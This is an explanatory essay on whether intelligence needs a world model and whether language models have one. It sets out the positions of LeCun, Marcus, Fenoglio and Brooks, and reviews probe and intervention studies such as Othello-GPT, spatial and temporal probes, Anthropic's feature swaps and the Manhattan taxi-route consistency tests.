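Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disagrees with him about both language models and the dangers of AI. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reported his conclusion that language had turned out to be the easy part and that AI was still a long way from understanding the physical world.

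LeCun argues that a system that acts has to predict the consequences of its actions, or nobody can be sure that it will do the job or do it safely. He described a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. This is Craik's small-scale model, or the stronger sense of "world model". Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports his view that language models instead have a good grasp of the knowledge contained in text, images and video, but no reliable understanding of physical cause and effect.

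He supports this with an estimate of how little information text contains, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, described on 30 November. Developers train a large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, and LeCun rounds it to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

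16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

On these figures, a small child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from their training text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what the child saw a moment earlier, whereas writers usually leave out what the reader already knows. Children born blind also come to understand the world without any of those 115 terabytes. They do have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so LeCun could be right that text is missing something important. If he is, the reason is what the data contain and whether the learner can act, neither of which is measured by counting bytes.

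LeCun's own design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, on which V-JEPA 2 was based. Suppose a robot arm is about to knock a cup of coffee off a table. Nobody could predict where each drop will land, and a system that tried to predict every pixel of the next video frame would waste most of its effort on such details. In JEPA, an encoder E turns each observation into a shorter, more abstract description. A predictor P then tries to work out the next description. In simplified form, where *x* is the current observation, *a* the action and *y* the next observation, training reduces the error

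‖P(E(*x*), *a*) − E(*y*)‖²

The encoder can leave out the drops and keep the fact that the cup will fall. An encoder that gave every scene the same description would reduce the error to zero but be useless, so the training method must also prevent that.

LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He has also described coding and mathematics as predictable sequences that suit language models. The exception for mathematics looked more significant six weeks later, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It seems hard to call a proof that nobody had found in all that time a predictable sequence. LeCun could still reply that mathematics never requires anyone to predict how a physical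 object will behave.

### Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks that intelligence needs world models and that language models lack them, but he means a different kind of model. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. One of his examples is the record of the board in a traditional chess program, which lists the piece on each square and changes after every move. Another is the desert ant's running record of its position.

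Marcus says that a language model has no identifiable data structure that stores its information about a particular person. He thinks this explains many of its errors. For example, a chatbot described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, although Shearer's birthplace is on the first page of his Wikipedia entry. According to Marcus, the chatbot had no record of Shearer to consult, so it reconstructed an answer from fragments of text.

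Part of this argument is too quick, because a trained network would have no labelled records even if it contained a world model, just as a rat's brain has place cells but no labels on them. Marcus knows that researchers have looked for unlabelled models. He accepted one result as solid, a network that kept track of the board in the game Othello, but said he knew of no other success. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a different objection in an earlier exchange, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He suggested that people don't have neat world models either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, occasional absurd mistakes don't show that a system has no model.

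Marcus has said that he isn't clear how LeCun defines "world model." A database that correctly listed every actor's birthplace would be a world model for Marcus, but LeCun would want something that could predict what happens next. Sutskever uses the term more loosely than either of them when he says that language models have a world model. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a language model has a world model without disagreeing about what is inside it.

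The Riemann proof did not change Marcus's mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that artificial general intelligence would not have needed that guidance. This is a fair point about the model's independence, but it doesn't show what the model had inside it while it did its share of the work.

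### Rejecting the premise

Some philosophers think both sides look for meaning in the wrong place. One is Fenoglio, whose paper *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026) builds on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games. For Wittgenstein, words have meaning because of how people use them in shared activities such as ordering, promising and joking, where others can correct a wrong move. Fenoglio adds the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to. Fenoglio argues that nobody can hold a language model to what it says, so all the meaning and responsibility in a conversation with one lie with the human.

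Fenoglio therefore calls it a category mistake to think that a richer internal model would bring a machine closer to meaning. He accuses LeCun of this mistake, and also Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic representations. LeCun and Goertzel disagree about almost everything in the design of AI systems, but both think the missing piece is a better model of the world.

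LeCun's supporters can reply that JEPA keeps only what matters for the task, much as people do, and does not try to copy the world. Fenoglio answers that an engineer decides what matters and builds it into the system's objectives, whereas the participants in a human practice argue about what matters and can change their minds.

Fenoglio is clear that no experiment could refute this. His conditions concern a speaker's standing among other speakers, and he says that they hold however capable the model becomes. But this also limits the scope of his argument. He accepts that internal representations may improve prediction and control, which is most of what LeCun wants from them. The ant with stilts on its legs misjudged the distance to its nest without belonging to any community that could correct it. Fenoglio's account of meaning in language does not explain what in the ant was wrong about the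 world.

### Where Brooks stands now

Brooks is as sceptical of language models as he was of symbolic planners. In a post of 5 May 2025, quoted in *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he granted that language models produce far more human-like text than any earlier chatbot. But he thought that they, like humanoid robots, impress people so much that people overestimate what the machines can do. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that he regards language models as masterful bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of someone who, unlike a liar, needs no idea of what is true.

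In September 2025 Brooks published a longer essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hope to teach robots to use their hands by training networks on videos of people at work. Brooks objected that videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and nobody has a good way to record what they detect while a person handles things. He also argued that networks had learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had first worked out how to prepare the data, which nobody has done for touch. In his view the robots lack the right contact with the world, a concern that recalls his earlier paper *Intelligence without Representation*.

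In one interview, with IEEE Spectrum in May 2023, Brooks sounded more like Marcus. He said GPT-4 was not a step towards general intelligence, because it had no underlying model of the world and no connection to the world. This complaint is consistent with his advice to use the world as its own model, since only an agent with sensors can follow that advice. A chatbot answering a question about Paris cannot look at Paris. Everything a system that only reads deals with is absent, so by Clark and Toribio's criterion its tasks are about as representation-hungry as tasks can be.

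### How the alliances crossed

The table sorts these people by their answers to two questions. The labels are rough because these people don't all mean the same thing by "world model".

| Who | Does intelligence need a world model? | Do language models have one? | What they want or expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Sutskever | Yes, because good prediction requires understanding | Yes, though Sutskever thinks they generalise badly | Networks form it themselves, even from text |
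| Olah | Takes no general position | They contain meaningful features and circuits | Researchers can find and read these |
| LeCun | Yes, to predict the results of actions | Not a reliable one | A new design that learns from video and action |
| Marcus | Yes, to keep track of things | No | Explicit, stable records |
| Fenoglio | The wrong question about meaning | Makes no difference to meaning | People supply the meaning |
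| Brooks | Not for most intelligent behaviour | No | Better contact with the world |

LeCun and Brooks both consider language easy compared with perceiving and acting. But LeCun concludes that machines need to predict the physical world, which is the part of Shakey that Brooks wanted to remove. LeCun's colleagues also want to keep fast reactions. 김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, proposed in October 2026 that robots should combine a world model with a second network that chooses movements quickly. Brooks was unimpressed by similar combinations in 1991.

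Marcus has less in common with Brooks than their shared scepticism suggests. His main objection to language models is not that they lack bodies, and a system with good enough databases could meet many of his demands without touching anything. He praises the General Problem Solver, a program Herbert Simon helped to write in 1957. Brooks cites insects to show how much an animal can do without symbols, while Marcus cites them to show that an ant needs a model. Still, both were among the founders of the robotics company Robust.AI in 2019.

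Brooks dismissed the connectionist hope that a network would form its own representations. Those who credit language models with representations have revived it. LeCun also expects a network to form its own representations, despite his criticisms, but he and Hinton disagree about whether text gives it enough to learn from. Of the people in the table, Marcus most doubts that proper world models will simply emerge.

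Fenoglio places himself in the tradition of Dreyfus and Brooks, but he thinks the world-model programme now includes their remedy, which was to give the machine a body and a situation to cope with. He is right about LeCun. One of the main arguments for building world models is now that machines need contact with the world, which was originally an argument against models.

### Money, surveys and neglected history

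People on all sides suspect that their opponents hold views that benefit them. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He tells audiences that language models will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), and AMI Labs stands to gain if they believe him. OpenAI and Anthropic, where Sutskever and Olah did much of their work, gain if people believe that language models will lead to it.

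The timing does not fit this explanation very well. LeCun published his plan for world models in 2022, while his employer was building language models of its own. Hinton was training networks to form representations in the 1980s, when there was little money in it, and he left Google in 2023. Both men held their beliefs before there was money in them. Some younger researchers have changed direction since, including Louis Castricato. He was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He may have been drawn by new funding or have honestly changed his mind, and we cannot tell from one career which is more common.

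The large companies don't form a single camp either. Quanta Magazine describes Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that a world model will emerge in a network trained on enough video, simulations and other data besides text. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) reports that Google is also developing separate world models for robots, and the company can fund both approaches without deciding which is right.

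Marcus blames "mostly sociological reasons" for neural network builders' attempts to do without explicit models, but he offers no evidence for this in the essay. He also mentions a simpler reason, which is that explicit models require people to write down who did what to whom, and this is slow and difficult. Engineers therefore had a practical motive to prefer networks that learn from text without that work.

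Surveys show that researchers were divided, though the best-known one dates from mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one per cent agreed, and 67 per cent agreed when the model also had images or data from sensors and motors. Many researchers therefore thought that grounding mattered, but the answers don't show how many thought that existing models had a world model, because the questions were about possible models and about understanding.

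In a later survey, for a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This result is closer to LeCun's view than to Hinton's, but people can doubt scaling for many reasons unrelated to representation. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026.

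The robots of the 1980s seldom come up in these arguments, according to a May 2026 blog post, *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* The blogger had never seen the subsumption architecture mentioned in the current discussion until Claude brought it up in a conversation about something else. But others do mention Brooks. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) traces today's interest in embodied AI to Brooks's 1991 paper, Fenoglio cites both Brooks and Dreyfus, and a robotics group at Brown University titled a book chapter on language models *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, after Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. One blogger's impression and three counterexamples can't establish how neglected the old debate is, and finding out would require counting citations in a large sample of papers on language models.

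## What has been found inside models trained on text?

Marcus accepts one network, which tracked the board in the game Othello, as a solid case of a learned world model. The network's training included no description of the board. The evidence for the world model comes from probes and interventions, and researchers have since used both methods on full-sized language models.

### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

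To build a probe, researchers run a network on thousands of inputs and save its activations at one layer. They label each set of activations with the fact they are looking for, such as whether a certain square of the board is empty, black or white. Then they fit a small classifier to most of the labelled examples and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a layer with 512 activations, it computes a score for each possible answer:

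score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

The probe outputs the answer with the highest score. Fitting the probe changes only its weights w, not the network. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to compute the fact, but the computation may happen in the probe. Suppose a network only stored the moves so far. Those moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its labelled examples and work out the correct board by replaying the game, even though the network had never computed it.

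A linear probe is too simple to do much of this, which is one reason to prefer it. Researchers can also fit the same probe to an untrained network, as Wijmans and colleagues did with the floor plans of their blind agents. If it does nearly as well there, training has added little to what the probe can recover.

Even a fact that the network has computed may be a mere correlate, like the delivery robot's motor temperature. To test this with an intervention, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with what it should be if the new answer were true. The predicted output has to be specific, because random damage to a network also changes its output.

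### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square, because the disc there may have changed colour several times.

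Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

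Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network. Training had clearly made the board easier to recover, but perhaps only by encoding the moves in a form the probe could use more easily. A reader of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* made a similar objection, that because any sequence of moves leads to exactly one board, a network that had learned only the statistics of moves would also have activations that correlate with the board.

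The intervention answers this objection. At the start of a game, black discs are on D4 and E5 and white discs are on D5 and E4, so Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on D5 were black, C5 and D6 would become illegal because they would no longer trap anything, E3 and F4 would stay legal, and F3 would become legal because it would trap E4 on a diagonal. If a network uses an internal board to choose its moves, flipping D5 on that board should produce exactly these changes.

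For 1,000 partly played games, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to the new colour. In a case they examined closely, the next layer changed the square back, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors per game from 2.68 to 0.12.

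In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence in the study, because the network could not have learned which moves follow such a position from any game in its training data, so it must have applied something like the rules to the edited board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. This explained why the linear probes had failed. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later, and a linear probe has fixed weights, so it cannot reverse its reading every other move. Linear probes for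 black and white classified only about 75 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6 per cent correctly.

This result removed most of the doubt about the probe, since a weighted sum cannot replay a game of Othello. It also made the intervention much simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer:

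x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the direction the probe found for "mine" or "yours", and α sets the size of the push. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. Pushing towards "empty" could also remove a disc, and left only 0.02 errors.

But the internal board did not explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game, and more often as the board filled up, the network had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggested that late in a game, when more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, the network can use simpler cues. Editing the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler cues at once.

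### A bag of heuristics

Participants in a training programme that Nanda ran in the summer of 2024 then studied how the network computes the board from the moves. Their best guess, in the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, was that it combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than using a single compact procedure.

One rule found inside a model trained on Othello games is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with an empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the middle layers picked out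 three quarters of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which may help because some moves, such as corners, can't be legal in the first few turns.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact procedure. Readers of the report questioned whether to expect one. The obvious way to find the board is to replay up to 60 moves in order, but the network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back in to compute the next one. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of local checks if you could see only the processor running it.

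The bag of heuristics finding is compatible with the earlier work, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. The network uses local rules to compute the board, and the interventions show that it then uses the board to predict moves. The finding does count against the idea that the network keeps a record of the board and updates it after every move, as a traditional chess program does. Othello-GPT works out each position afresh from the moves. It therefore falls short of Marcus's standard of a persistent record, even though he accepts it as an example. The rules might also explain its rare illegal moves, if these occur in unusual positions where the rules give the wrong answer.

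Othello-GPT is a tiny network trained only on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features of the board. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one network's design. But the task was still a game with exact rules and complete records, whereas ordinary text describes a much larger world and leaves most of it out.

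### Places, dates and a simulated robot

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights the names of nearly 40,000 places and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also fitted probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

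Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. On the world map, the linear probe of the largest model scored 0.911, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark also explained how such a result could be misleading. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could still learn from its labelled examples that places in France are near latitude 46 and places in Kenya are near the equator. The probe would then produce a fairly good map of the world, even though the model had not recorded where any country is.

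To test this, they fitted the probe without one country at a time, then used it to place that country's towns and landmarks. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. For each name, they measured error as the share of names that the probe put closer to that name's true location or date than it put the name itself. Guessing would give an error of 0.5.

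| Names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights | Error, 70 billion weights | Error with the country, period etc. left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
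| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the world, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cuts across countries. For New York, the probe did little better than guessing once a borough was missing. Accuracy fell much less for dates.

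They also found individual neurons that respond to place or time, and ran some basic interventions on them. However, most of their evidence concerns what the activations contain rather than how the model uses that information. They did not claim to have found a model that can be run, and Mitchell classes such findings as maps. On a scale she takes from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, a map ranks above a look-up table but below an orrery, a clockwork model whose planets move. An orrery in turn ranks below a simulator that can answer what-if questions.

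In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard developed a more direct check on what the probe learns. They trained a transformer on programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed the grid's state before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. Probes could still recover these intermediate states, such as the robot's position and direction, and they became more accurate as the transformer trained.

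Jin and Rinard tested whether the network had merely stored the commands, leaving the probe to learn to carry them out. They invented a second set of meanings for the commands, in which, for example, the command for turning left might make the robot turn right. They worked out where the robot would have gone under these meanings and fitted new probes to the same activations. If the probes were interpreting stored commands, they should have learned the invented meanings as easily as the original ones. They did noticeably worse, so the network itself had done some of the interpreting. Like the test with the missing countries, this control doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

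### Left, right and behind

More recent work adds interventions. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion weights sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. After reducing the probes' directions to the three dimensions of greatest variation, they found that "left" pointed almost exactly away from "right", and that the sum of "above" and "right" was within about 7 degrees of the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full set of activations, the sum and the diagonal direction were 67 degrees apart, so the neat geometry holds in only a small part of what the model computes.

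The researchers then added one of these directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer changed as intended in 74 per cent of 600 attempts. The directions for "above", "below" and "left" worked every time, but the one for "behind" worked only 5 times in 100.

This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, even where the intervention worked every time. The researchers pushed the model towards "left" and checked whether it answered "left", but it would also do so if the push merely made that word more likely. In Othello, flipping one disc changed which moves the model treated as legal on other squares. A comparable test would make the same push and then ask about something that depends on the cup's position, such as what it would hit if it fell.

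### Cleaning a cloud

If language models have learned only surface statistics, the probability they give a sentence should be the best guide to whether it describes something possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* with eleven models, from GPT-2 to models with 13 billion weights. Their sentences described events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable).

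For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for its partner and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a direction in the activations, say from impossible to probable. They then tested the direction on new pairs from other studies by checking which sentence lay further along it. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this method was at least as accurate as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and in some cases much more accurate. This was also true for misleading pairs made of the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The method was less accurate in smaller models.

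Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible, after fitting a simple formula to people's answers about other events. When asked whether someone could clean a cloud, 5 per cent of people said it was possible. The directions in Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, predicted 9 per cent, while sentence probability predicted 57 per cent. The percentages who thought someone could stay awake for five hours, five days and five years were 100, 53 and 5. The directions predicted 94, 67 and 25 per cent, while sentence probability predicted about 60 per cent each time.

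The activations therefore contain information about what can happen in the world that the probability of a sentence doesn't reveal. The researchers report preliminary evidence that the directions can also steer what a model writes. Still, a model could sort events correctly without an internal account of why some of them, such as cleaning a cloud, are impossible. The researchers suggest testing for such an account with sentences that break different laws of physics.

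### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers who use a probe must decide in advance what to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a method that avoids this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, reaches an answer. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the text that activates them, then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer.

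One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" often occur near "Austin". The graph of the model's features showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and a more direct path also led from Dallas to the answer.

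The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a better test than pushing towards "left", because the researchers changed only the state and the model supplied the capital. The swap also works for places other than American states, but sometimes needs a stronger push.

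Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas circuit shows that a language model can reason through an unstated intermediate step, but not how often it does so.

### Spiders, ants and what a probe leaves out

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some numbers. Its method finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

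J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates which words those activations make the model more likely to write, next or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the method detects it in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such a swap produced the answer that fit the substituted concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of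 the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the animal worked best at earlier layers than swapping the number did. This is evidence against the the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6". The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent to match. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of numbers failed especially often, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the method finds the wrong directions for them.

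Another experiment shows how little a probe can reveal about what a model uses, since most of what the probe found made little difference to the answer. For each unstated middle step, such as China, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it. This gave them an ordinary probe direction, which they split into the part their method could express in words and the rest. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the first part fixed.

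Whether the model uses a representation also depends on the task. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was present in the activations in both cases, but only the first task relied on it. Packard and McGaugh's well-trained rats also knew where the food was while they turned out of habit.

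The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text, over a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, the model failed almost all the questions that had an unstated middle step, but it still classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Much of what a language model does may therefore need nothing like a chain of internal representations, which is roughly what Brooks said about people. However, the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss other representations in the model.

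### Brooks's prediction

Brooks had no hope that representations would arise by themselves in connectionist networks, but one did in Othello-GPT. Its builders chose the network's size and training games but did not give it a model of the board. The network formed one in training, and changing that model changes its moves as the rules of Othello require. The swaps in Claude also suggest that representations can arise this way, though less clearly. Philosophers still dispute whether such structures should be called representations.

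Brooks also thought that representations exist only in the eye of the observer. This fits some probe results, since a probe can impose an observer's categories on a network, but it does not fit Othello-GPT. Researchers first looked for black and white pieces in that network and only later discovered that it was using different categories.

His claim that representations are unnecessary is harder to test this way, because finding one in a network does not show that the network needed it. The network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it is. This resembles the approach of his allies Agre and Chapman, whose program Pengi kept track of the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now without giving each bee a name.

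## Do language models behave as if they had one consistent model of the world?

Probes and interventions need access to a network's activations. Researchers can also test a model without that access, by checking whether its answers are consistent with each other. A driver who works from one map of a town will give the same directions from the town hall to the station no matter how she reached the town hall. If a model's directions change with the route it took to the town hall, it isn't working from one map, regardless of what a probe can find in its activations.

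### Same place, same way on

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game. A model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and it should distinguish histories that lead to different states.

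Suppose a town has a single street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A car starts at A, and its history is the list of moves it has made.

| History | Car is now at | Legal next move | Then "east, east"? | Then "west, west"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | B | East or west | Legal | Illegal |
| East, east, west | B | East or west | Legal | Illegal |
| East, east | C | East or west | Illegal | Legal |

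The first two histories both end at B. A model that allowed "east, east" after only one of them would not treat them as leading to the same place, which Vafa and colleagues call a failure of compression. A model that allowed the same continuations at B and C would fail to distinguish the two junctions. It would still get the next move right, because a car can go either way at each junction, and its mistake would only show two moves later.

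Earlier tests had mostly checked models' next moves. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next moves are right after every possible history has recovered all the rules, but a model can get almost every next move right and still be far from recovering them. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

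### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The researchers used records of real taxi rides to generate turn-by-turn routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route listed an origin, a destination and then compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, another followed paths that would be shortest if traffic had changed the effective length of some streets, and the third moved through the streets at random. The researchers trained a new transformer on each set, with 89 million weights for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two. These small networks were trained only on directions, so they show what this kind of training can produce but are weaker evidence about a modern chatbot.

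On the usual measures, nearly 100 per cent of the networks' next turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys. The table compares a probe for the car's current junction with the new measures. Compression is how often a network allowed the same continuations after two histories that led to the same state. Distinction recall is the share of the true differences between two states that the network detected. The last three columns give the share of routes that were valid when each of the network's turns had some chance of being replaced with another legal turn picked at random.

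| Training routes | Probe finds junction | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% chance | Valid, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Some of the low scores can be explained without assuming that the network's map is wrong. A network that has learned to take only the shortest path will reject a legal turn that leads to a longer route, which lowers its distinction recall even if its map includes the street. The compression score is harder to explain this way. The best route from a junction depends on where the car is and where it is going, not on how it got there, so a network that worked out shortest paths from a map should have scored well.

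Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their drawing program kept the real junctions and added a false street only when no real one would fit. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether a few slips in otherwise correct routes could produce such a map, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

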